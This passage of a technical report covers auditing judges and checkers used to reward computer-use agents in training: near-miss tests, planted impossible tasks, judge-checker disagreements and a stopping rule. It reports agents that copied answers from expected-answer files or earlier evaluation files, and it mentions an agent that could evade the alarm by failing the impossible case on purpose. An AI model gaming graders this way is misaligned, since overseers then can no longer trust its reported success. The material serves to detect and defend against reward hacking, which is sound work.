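Scale's judge, a model that grades against a list of criteria, gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If GRPO compared those copies as a group, their advantages would be −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. Random errors like these mainly slow learning.

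The judge also made a systematic error with charts. It gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5. The software that prepared its input had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts, and the judge marked the chart items correct anyway, while stating that it could not verify their data. A policy could exploit this error because a wrong chart would earn as much as a right one. After the team added a vision model to read the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and a memo with one bar pointing the wrong way scored 0.35.

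A GUI team can run a similar test by deleting the decisive screenshot from a successful run. If the judge still accepts the run, it may be giving credit for an outcome that is not shown in its input.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary checks are weak, although the checkers that missed the wrong numbers came from its own pipeline. The researchers introduced the errors by hand, so their tests show which errors these checkers would accept, but not whether a policy would find them during training.

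### A weak rubric and a cheating agent

Shi, Sharma and colleagues distinguish whether an agent could game the rubric from whether a particular agent did. In one task, an agent had to clean a messy dataset and produce a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. Most of the reward came from matching the reference values, and the same figures earned credit in all three files. An agent could score well by reproducing those values without cleaning the data, which is a flaw in the rubric even if no agent ever exploits it.

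In another task, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers, extracted the text and copied it. The record of its actions shows that it cheated, which the finished reports alone would not have revealed.

A team needs runs from several stages of training for evidence that training taught the agent to cheat. Answers to the two questions are not enough, because a team can test a rubric before training and can find cheating in a single run.

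### Testing checkers with near-misses

The reference answer is a poor test of a checker, because a program that accepts everything will also accept the reference. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used a stricter procedure to audit the official checkers of several agent benchmarks. For the mail task, it would work as follows:

1. Flip the switch and click Save. The checker must accept this.
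2. Do nothing. The checker must reject this.
3. Flip the switch without clicking Save. This is a near-miss, a correct solution with one step removed or one value changed, and the checker must reject it.
4. Open an unrelated page, then flip the switch and click Save. The checker must accept this harmless variation.
5. Delete one test from the checker's code. At least one of the attempts above should now get the wrong verdict. Otherwise, they do not exercise that test.
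6. Repeat everything three times, and have a person examine every unexpected verdict.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed defects in the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work. One checker, for a data-processing task, compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passed a survival analysis whose survival times were random numbers.

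The confirmed count probably understates the problem. A model read the checkers' code and reported 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute them and failed for 158. The team could test only some of those 158 by running an example, and 31 of the 70 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's setup. Of the 158 reports, 91 described checkers that were too lenient and 29 described ones that were too strict.

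The checker in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, also accepted near-misses. On 33 of 146 tasks, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss. Across those 33 tasks, it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. On another 23 tasks, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

Most of these tasks do not involve a GUI, so the defect rates may not apply to GUI checkers. But the same mistakes are possible when a checker reads an application's data. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop environments, tests the programs that read this data and repairs those that fail before using them for rewards.

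### When a judge and a checker disagree

Wan and colleagues compared GUI checkers' existing verdicts on about 1,000 recorded runs with those of a strong judge, the commercial agent Codex. The verdicts differed on 71 runs. A person reviewed these without knowing the source of each verdict, and sided with Codex on 48 and the checkers on 23.

This person therefore sided with the judge in 68% of the disagreements, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The checkers were wrong on at least 4.8% of all runs. Their error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the runs where the judge and checker agreed.

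Checker errors affect how the gap J − G should be interpreted. At the end of training with CUAJudge, at least 17.7% of runs passed the judge but failed the checker. If the checkers gave the wrong result on 4.8% of all runs, at least 12.9% would still be false successes. Probably fewer than two thirds of the 17.7% were real successes, because CUAJudge is probably a weaker judge than Codex and so is likely to be right in a smaller share of its disagreements with the checkers.

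The unconfirmed gain depends on how the checker's error rate changes during training. If the checker wrongly rejects 4.8% of runs both before and after training, and the judge accepts those runs each time, the errors cancel out. If those wrong rejections rise from zero to 4.8%, they add 4.8 points to the unconfirmed gain. Subtracting them would reduce CUAJudge's gain from 25.0 points to 20.2, and could eliminate SeekJudge's gain of 4.2 and OS-Themis's gain of 2.9. A team should therefore review runs by hand before treating a gain below about five points as reward hacking.

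Some checkers are much less accurate. On AgentRewardBench, rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that people judged successful, and people judged 16.2% of the accepted runs to be failures. A policy that succeeded in 30% of its runs would have a measured success rate of about 20% under checks with these error rates.

Lenient checkers create the opposite problem. If the judge and the checker both accept a skipped Save, J and G can rise together while the policy learns to skip Save. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss this, so an audit also needs a random sample of runs that both accepted.

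### What human reviewers miss

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* shows that people also overlook failures. The paper, by researchers at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, describes how they built a judge called the Universal Verifier. The judge writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run, so that it cannot adapt them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It then scores the run twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots as well, and looks for claims that the screenshots contradict.

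On 140 runs with human labels, this judge accepted 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. The researchers used those runs to develop the judge, so its results on 106 other runs are a better measure of its accuracy. It accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes in that second set. On the same 106 runs, WebJudge, an established judge for web tasks, accepted 40% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes.

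The Universal Verifier needs 65 model calls to judge a typical run with 47 screenshots, so it may be better suited to checking a sample of training runs than every run. The researchers did not train a policy on its verdicts, so its low false-positive rate does not guarantee that it would resist reward hacking.

Two outside annotators labelled each of the 106 runs, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then with its verdict and reasons. In the first stage, they disagreed with each other on 22 runs. After reading the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 of their individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator reported giving too much credit to work that looked methodical, such as a run in which the agent found the right list of maps but never gave it to the user.

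The researchers conclude that the verifier helped people notice failures. Some annotators may also have deferred to it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A team could test for deference by showing reviewers a few false reasons and counting how many they accept. Collecting a blind verdict first helps in either case because it preserves the reviewer's independent opinion.

An expert in the same project re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that people had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert applied the project's own definition of success, so some of the eight disagreements may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes by the original labellers.

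### Impossible tasks as alarms

A task that no honest agent can pass needs no human review, since any pass is suspicious. Wahi discovered this by accident in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). His system used one language model to rewrite another's instructions, mostly for contract review, and kept changes that raised the score. It did not train a model's weights or operate a GUI.

One case in a set of 47 contract cases had a faulty expected answer, which treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would give that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47 because the agents had found files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every test set, so that a perfect score triggers an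 investigation.

The alarm would miss an agent that copied most answers but deliberately failed the impossible case, although Wahi has not seen this happen. His results come from single runs on small test sets, using internal systems that others cannot inspect.

For GUI agents, a team could test the judge with tasks whose requested change cannot happen, such as saving a setting on a test site where the server rejects every save. If the judge reports that the agent saved the setting, the verdict is a false success. The audit should not flag an agent that correctly reports failure. These tasks belong outside the training set, because a false success during training would earn a reward.

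An audit should also cover the code that converts the judge's text into a number. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software silently gave every item a score of 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings, so the system selected the broken instructions as an improvement. In GUI training, a team can feed empty and garbled verdicts to the parser and confirm that none earns a reward.

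### An audit schedule for one training run

The following schedule is this report's own synthesis, and none of the works above tests it as a whole. It assumes a training run like the main one in *OpenWebRL*, with 90 iterations of about 480 judged runs each. The results in the example are invented.

Before training, the team tests its checkers with near-misses and sets aside some impossible tasks. It then measures the judge's false-positive rate on runs of the untrained policy. For example, the judge might accept 40% of those runs. Reviewers examine 216 accepted runs and find 22 false successes, about 10%. They also examine 100 rejected runs and find that 90 really failed. So about 4 of every 100 runs are false successes and 54 are correctly rejected failures, which makes the false-positive rate 4/58, or about 7%. The team also tests the judge on recordings of likely tricks, such as skipping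 Save, because a judge with a low average rate can still miss a particular trick.

The sample of 216 accepted runs comes from the usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin e at 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.04^2} \approx 216$$

If the true share of false successes is 10%, the estimate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin of error to two percentage points would require about 864 runs. The formula assumes independent runs, but attempts at the same task tend to fail in similar ways, so reviewers should take as few runs as possible from any one GRPO group.

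During training, a second evaluator scores a random tenth of the runs, 48 per iteration. This evaluator is a reliable checker where one exists and a different judge otherwise. At the price that Sun and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 4.8, all 4,320 verdicts would cost about $340. The team separately counts runs that only the judge accepts and runs that only the second evaluator accepts. If the unconfirmed gain exceeds five points, or the judge accepts more runs on the impossible tasks than before, the team holds the next human review early.

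Otherwise, humans review 216 randomly chosen accepted runs at each of iterations 30, 60 and 90. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes per run for their labels. At that rate, one review would take about 170 hours, or less if one person reviewed each run and a second reviewed only the doubtful cases.

Reviewers also look for newly rewarded behaviour by grouping accepted runs by features such as length, final page and whether the agent clicked Save, then examining the groups that have become much more common since training began. A random sample of 216 accepted runs has an 89% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that makes up 1% of them, but one or two examples are easy to overlook. Runs chosen for a suspicious feature must stay out of the random sample, because they would inflate the estimated share of false successes.

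The stopping rule ends training if false successes per 100 runs have risen by more than real ones since the previous review, and the rise is larger than sampling error can explain. The number of false successes is the number of runs the judge passes per 100, multiplied by the share of those passes that are false. The remaining passes are real successes.

| Review | Judge's pass rate (%) | False successes among 216 accepted runs | False successes per 100 runs | Real successes per 100 runs |
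|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 22 | 4.1 | 35.9 |
| Iteration 30 | 52 | 26 | 6.3 | 45.7 |
| Iteration 60 | 63 | 65 | 19.0 | 44.0 |

At iteration 30, real successes have risen by about 10 points and false successes by about 2, so training continues. By iteration 60, the judge's pass rate has risen by another 11 points, but false successes have risen by almost 13, with a margin of about 4.5. Real successes have not improved, so the team stops training and returns to the policy saved at iteration 30.

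The rule doesn't require proof that the judge's reward caused the change, because a policy that produces more false successes and no more real ones is not worth training further under that judge. The team then repairs the judge and rescores the saved runs before resuming training. It should also replace any audit cases used for the repair, because if it repeatedly adjusts the judge to pass the same audit, a good result will no longer show that the judge catches other tricks. For software written by agents, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly recommends withholding the audit material from the agent so that it does not become a new target.
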